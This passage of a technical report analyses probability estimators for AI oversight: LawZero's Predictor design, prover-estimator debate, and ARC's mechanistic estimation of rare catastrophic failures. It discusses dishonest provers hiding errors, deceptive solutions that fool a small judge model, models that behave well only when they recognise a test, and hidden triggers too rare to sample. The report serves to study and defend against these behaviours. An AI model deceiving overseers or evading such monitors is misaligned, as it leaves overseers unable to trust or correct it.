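In the second experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to applied mathematics problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But when it scored about five solutions to related problems together, the honest ones raised each other's probability more. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related problems amounts to being truthful. This goes too far, since solutions that all repeat the same mistake also raise each other's probability. The researchers do note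 that the result may not extend to unprompted deception.

### LawZero's Predictor

LawZero's planned Scientist AI is meant to connect probabilities to evidence as well as to each other. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that it would be accurate.

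Before training, a program converts every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements become factual records. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who claimed what, where and when. "Euler conjectured in 1769 that no three fourth powers add up to a fourth power" is a communication act, whereas Elkies's counterexample is a factual record. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the purpose with the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, but the Predictor would only learn more about the people who make it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that users would ask questions in the factual form, so the answer should be the probability that a claim is true rather than the probability that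 someone would make it.

The Predictor can't learn this form from settled facts alone, because most sources are communication acts, which record that someone claimed some statement x. For each such record, training must include "x is true" as a latent variable, an unobserved fact that may help explain the record. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further latent statements, which for a conjecture might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor would then give each step a probability.

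The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given all the records. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when every estimate equals the posterior. If the probabilities of the steps in an argument don't support the probability given to its conclusion, they violate the rules of probability and increase the loss. Always answering 0.5 would also increase the loss, but it would not increase a penalty that only measures inconsistency.

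Swapping true and false is harder to rule out. Suppose 90 of an author's 100 settled claims were correct. A Predictor that swapped true and false only for unsettled claims would have to treat the author as right 90 percent of the time on settled claims and 10 percent on the rest. No record contradicts this, but it takes a longer description, and the design favours shorter ones. Bengio and colleagues expect this preference to give the latent statements their ordinary meaning, but they treat that as an assumption to test. An author's unsettled claims may also actually be less reliable, since they are often harder.

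The paper sets requirements for the loss and for the program that sorts the records, but it gives no finished version of either and leaves experiments to future work.

### What the accuracy argument establishes

Bengio and colleagues treat observable statements separately from other statements. A statement is observable if someone could in principle observe it or deduce it from observations. For observable statements whose truth follows from the data, they argue that with enough data and computation, the Predictor's classification as "true", "false" or "unknown" matches the posterior's.

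Other statements, such as claims about a person's intentions, are unobservable and may remain unsettled however much data is collected. For these, the argument concerns only the posterior's value. "The posterior probability that this person is lying is below 0.3" is either true or false, because the data and the prior determine that number. If the Predictor's estimates are within 0.05 of the posterior, an estimate below 0.25 establishes that the statement is true. The posterior may still be wrong about the person.

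Both results assume that training succeeds, meaning that with enough computation, the Predictor's estimates approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions users ask. Serious overconfidence, such as an estimate above 0.9 where the posterior is below 0.8, would then become rare. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly the estimates converge, and it allows mistakes on rare questions, which someone could seek out.

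### Is there a posterior for a mathematical claim?

Under ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a provable claim has probability 1 before any data arrives. Bengio and colleagues accept that the target may be 0 or 1 for theorems, contradictions and other consequences of the data. The target is then well defined for every claim that the axioms settle, but it is just 1 if the claim is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If the Predictor gives 0.7 to a provable conjecture, its estimate is 0.3 too low, and the target provides no basis for treating 0.7 as the right degree of belief. More computation can't remove this error for every claim, because no program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

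The paper's mathematics also allows another reading, since it doesn't build in logical constraints among statements. If the prior gives some weight to logically impossible worlds, an unproved theorem can have a posterior of 0.7. That number depends heavily on how the prior spreads its weight over those worlds, which the paper doesn't specify. Learning proven theorems by conditioning also raises the problem of trolling. Like Eisenstat's untrollable estimator, the design conditions both on which statement the data collector recorded and on its being true. But Eisenstat's guarantees depend on a specific prior, while Bengio and colleagues instead assume that nobody has selected the data in order to mislead.

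The question affects non-mathematical claims too. "The posterior probability that this person is lying is below 0.3" is a mathematical claim, and usually one that takes far too much computation to settle. The Predictor would be uncertain about it because it lacks computation rather than data, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that kind of uncertainty to future work.

Training with a proper scoring rule on settled claims gives the estimator a different target, close to Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimator. Under this target, 0.7 can be the right estimate for a provable claim, but only relative to a chosen distribution of problems.

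## Which properties does an overseer rely on?

An overseer is a person or program that has to decide whether to trust what an AI system claims or does. Overseers need different things from an estimator, and two proposals are detailed enough to compare. In the first, the estimator argues with another AI system about a single claim. In the second, it predicts how often a neural network will fail.

### A debate about probabilities

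In a recursive debate, one AI system splits a hard claim into subclaims, an opponent challenges one of them, and the two repeat this until a person can judge what is left. A dishonest system can exploit this by splitting the claim so that nobody can tell which part contains the mistake. The opponent may detect a mistake and still lose, because it has to identify the subclaim that contains it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. It acts as an estimator and only states probabilities. The other system, the prover, has to say which of them is wrong:

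1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small payment if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q ways in which the subclaims could be true or false.
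4. A program draws one of these combinations at random, using the estimator's probabilities, and works out whether the claim would then be true. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result (1 or 0) minus the earlier probability, which may be negative. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim's probability under test.
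6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, including the small reward in step 1. Step 4 checks coherence by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. Potash compared direct and assembled answers in much the same way, but here the prover gains only by predicting the direction of the gap between them.

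### Wrong, but not detectably wrong

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a long calculation into ten steps, one of which is wrong. A quick check of the final result shows that there is a mistake, but neither the prover nor the estimator can find it. The estimator gives the whole calculation a probability of 0 of being correct and each step a probability of 0.9. In its joint distribution, exactly one step is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be wrong.

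Nine of the ten step probabilities are too low by 0.1, and one is too high by 0.9. If the prover picks a step at random and calls its probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages zero. Calling it too high also averages zero. The estimator therefore doesn't have to identify the wrong step, as long as the prover can't identify it either.

If the prover could tell that the mistake was in the last five steps, it could pick one of the first five, say "too low" and earn 0.1 every time. The estimator would then have to give each of the first five steps a probability of 1 and each of the last five 0.8.

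The condition behind this is outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test f is a function with values between −1 and 1 that sees the question x, a set of answers and the estimator's distribution p. The estimator satisfies the condition if, for every test in a chosen class,

|average of f(x, true answers, p) − average of f(x, answers drawn from p, p)| < δ.

In the debate, the class contains every test that a small program could run by consulting the prover a few times. For a single yes/no claim with true answer y and estimate p, the difference between the two averages equals

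E[(y − p) × (f(x, 1, p) − f(x, 0, p))].

Outcome indistinguishability therefore amounts to X-accuracy for every predictor the prover could compute from the question and the estimate. Calibration follows if the class includes the right tests, such as one that outputs the answer when p is between 0.7 and 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

With several subclaims, the tests also cover how the answers are related. In the true answers, exactly one of the ten steps is always wrong. If the estimator treated the steps as independent, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct, exactly one step would be wrong in only 39 percent of its random draws, so a test that counts wrong steps would detect the difference.

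To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for all combinations. They look for a test that can distinguish these from the truth, adjust the probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and repeat. After at most about 2^q/δ² corrections, no test in the class succeeds. Nobody can run this procedure, because measuring how well a test succeeds requires the true answers. Training would have to find a suitable estimator through the rewards in the debate.

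The estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split, because it must handle all 2^q combinations explicitly. This factor is 128 for q = 2, about 164,000 for q = 5 and about 11 billion for q = 10. The theorem therefore treats q as a small constant. However, smaller splits require more rounds. Reaching one of a million basic steps takes six rounds with ten subclaims per split and twenty with two.

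### Stability

The estimator might be the dishonest one. Suppose all ten steps are right, but the estimator gives the whole calculation a probability of 0 and each step 0.9. These probabilities are as consistent as before, so step 4 of the debate does not expose the error. When a person confirms the step that the prover picks, the estimator is off by only 0.1, because its error of 1 on the whole calculation is spread evenly over the ten steps.

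Stability limits how far an error can shrink in this way. A split is ρ-stable if an estimator that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε gets the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, for every possible pattern of errors among the subclaims. For ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, because the probability of at least one mistake reaches 10ε when each step fails with probability ε and no two fail together.

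Claims that rest on much overlapping evidence are more stable. Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. At least five of those 20 findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong findings is at most 20ε, so the probability of five or more is at most 20ε/5 = 4ε. The claim that most studies support the drug is therefore 4-stable.

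An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself, as above.

The protocol compensates for shrinking errors by multiplying the payments by ρ from one round to the next. With a single split, the payments have weights of 1/ρ² for the first answer, 1/ρ for the consistency check and 1 for the person's judgment. The ten-step calculation shows what happens if the designer sets ρ too low:

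| ρ used for the payments | An honest estimator loses | The dishonest estimator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With ρ = 2, lying pays. With ρ = 10, honesty is cheaper, but the payment that rewards a correct prover is very small.

### What the debate guarantees

The main theorem concerns a debate with d splits and has two parts. The first, completeness, protects an honest prover. Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim for all but a small share γ of questions, and its splits are ρ-stable for all but a share γ. Then, for all but a share 2γ of questions, the prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.

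Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest prover. For every prover there is an estimator, built from a limited number of calls to that prover, that keeps the prover's average payment to at most

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover that is right 80 percent of the time can therefore earn only about 80 percent as much as one that is always right. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable split can make the protocol reject a correct argument but doesn't help a dishonest prover. The margin η is useful only if it is well below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator's size grows as 1/η². With ρ = 4 and six splits, this multiplies the size by at least 270 million.

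These guarantees are weakest for mathematical proofs. If all q steps are essential, ρ equals q, and after d splits the reward for honesty is about as small as the chance of reaching a single wrong step by picking subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Even for those claims, more stability requires a larger estimator. Putting all 30 drug studies into one split would multiply the estimator's size by more than 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷.

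The theorem's estimator is also specific to one prover. A different prover might detect errors that the first one couldn't, so the estimator has to keep adapting as the prover learns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that the person's judgments in the last round are correct.

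### Failures too rare to sample

In the second proposal, the overseer wants to know how often a model would do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector, a program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Its average over all the model's inputs is the probability of catastrophe. If a program generates the inputs, this probability is a mathematical quantity, though calculating it exactly would take far too much computation. Ten thousand test runs without a catastrophe can't show whether the probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

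Knowing how the model works could help an overseer estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million. But the result depends heavily on independence. If two of the conditions always occur together and the third is independent of them, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

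Stated precisely, the conjecture known as the matching sampling principle is that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type an explanation no longer than roughly the network itself, such that the estimator:

- takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs
- has an average squared error no larger than sampling would have with that many inputs
- is mechanistic.

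The first version of this conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. In the current version, the network takes a second input, the context, and the estimator has to predict the network's average output for a randomly chosen context. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context.

The third requirement still has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't checked resembles behaviour it has checked. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

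Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 have the value +1 and 480 have −1, so the values add up to 40.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40/1,000 | 0.04 |
| Mechanistic | 40/2³⁰ | 0.00000004 |

Sampling divides the sum of the checked values by the number checked, which assumes that the unchecked values follow the same pattern. The mechanistic method divides that sum by the size of the whole range, because it counts every unchecked value as zero on average. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate.

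This assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that values for different numbers are unrelated. The first assumption is a theorem, but the second had no proof when the Center wrote. The Riemann hypothesis does imply that the sum of the values stays about as close to zero as it would if they were unrelated.

If λ were +1 for every number, sampling would give the right answer of 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.000001 after 1,000 checks and would stay near zero until somebody supplied an argument for the pattern. But selected evidence distorts the mechanistic estimate less. A person who showed only numbers with the value +1 could move the sampling estimate to 1, but 1,000 such numbers would move the mechanistic estimate by less than a millionth. Selected evidence matters for AI systems because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass every test.

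### Random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons. These networks repeatedly multiply a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a simple function to each resulting number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator is given the weights of one network and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. It does this by applying the cumulant propagation described earlier for circuits, layer by layer.

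For random weights and a fixed number of layers, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that the method reaches a given mean squared error in about 1/n of the time sampling takes, where n is the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and error targets that are small enough relative to n. The original form of cumulant propagation handled a neuron's relation to itself too roughly, and without a correction its error didn't shrink as the networks grew wider.

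In experiments with networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The advantage is larger for rare events. In another experiment, the researchers estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 samples require. Once the true probability falls below about 1 in 5,700, sampling does worse than always answering zero. The mechanistic method's typical error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

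The Center hopes to use such estimates to train models. Ordinary training adjusts a model on sampled inputs, which may never include one that causes a rare catastrophe. A mechanistic estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training could reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe without an example of one. In a first test, a small network learned to imitate a random network this way, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

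Training a model to lower its estimated risk can make the model safer, but it can also produce a model whose risk the estimator understates. Cumulant propagation can even return negative probabilities, and training that only minimised the estimate would favour networks on which it did so. The Center therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even on networks found by searching for its mistakes, which average accuracy over random networks doesn't guarantee.

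### Trained networks and the no-coincidence principle

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the higher cumulants it ignores are small. Training can make them large by arranging the weights so that many small effects add up. The Center reported in 2025 that the method should fail even on networks with one hidden layer if the last set of weights is chosen badly enough, because it may then ignore the largest cumulants.

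The Center is optimistic because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof. Similarly, if a trained network is far more accurate than the estimate for random networks predicts, something about its structure should explain the difference, and an estimator could use that explanation.

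The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a restricted version of this idea as a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits without losing information. Call such a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with probability 1/1,024. If the circuit behaved randomly, the probability that it is special would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit is special for an obvious reason, since it turns the final n zeros into ones.

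According to the conjecture, a fast program can check reasons of this kind. The program would take a circuit and a fairly short piece of advice. It would accept every special circuit when given the right advice, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice would make it accept. If the conjecture required the program to reject every circuit that isn't special, whatever the advice, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every special circuit has a short proof that it is special. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

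Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose wide random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture. They show that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. This near-independence would make a coincidence among the outputs noticeable.

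Even if every trained network has an explanation, finding it may be infeasible. Cryptographers widely believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond the program's outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would not reveal the explanation. The Center therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure appears. It conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training itself.

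### Objections to the plan

The plan drew detailed objections in 2025. One is that the network itself doesn't contain an explanation for everything it does. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did, and no analysis of the weights will reveal why Paris became the capital. An explanation could take such regularities as given, but it would then need a rule against also assuming that the model behaves well when asked.

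In 2026 the Center proposed treating the data and the network differently. Its estimator can learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody has optimised those frequencies to deceive an overseer. Training may have optimised the network's weights to deceive one, so the estimator has to work out mechanistically what the network does with such requests. The Center has spent little time on this part of the plan, and a real dataset doesn't neatly separate facts about the world from results of computation.

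Another objection is that a search for the best explanation could exhaust its resources discovering physics that the model never learned, before reaching anything relevant to safety. For example, a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A reply in the comments under *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) is that the explanation should cover all the structure the model has learned, but not the endless unstructured detail of its behaviour. The estimator would work out that detail case by case, using more computation when an overseer needs more accuracy.

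A correct estimate can also be useless. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. A random input would contain them with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to influence training. Watching the model learn this trigger might expose it, but nobody has demonstrated this approach on a trained network.

Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, thinks it very likely that explanations exist but gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the network. In *Returning to ARC* he gives about a 10 percent chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months. He also concedes that the Center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

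### The two uses compared

The table sets both uses against the seven properties from the beginning of the report.

| Property | Prover-estimator debate | Estimating rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on negations and conjunctions | needed: each split uses a joint distribution, and payments depend on consistency between rounds | helpful: many rare failures are conjunctions |
| Respect for proofs | helpful: Lean could settle mathematical subclaims | helpful: it would exclude negative probabilities once someone proves the bound |
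| Linearity for quantities | not used: the debate concerns only claims | needed: every matrix multiplication relies on it |
| Convergence | not used: the debate ends after a fixed number of rounds | needed, at a known rate: the error has to shrink at least as fast as with sampling |
| Resistance to selected evidence | needed, against one prover at a time: the prover chooses the splits and the subclaims | helpful: the overseer's own program supplies the explanation |
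| Unpredictable errors | needed, against tests about as powerful as the prover | needed, even while training searches for errors |
| Calibration | needed: the tests for unpredictable errors include it | not used: the requirement is a low average squared error |
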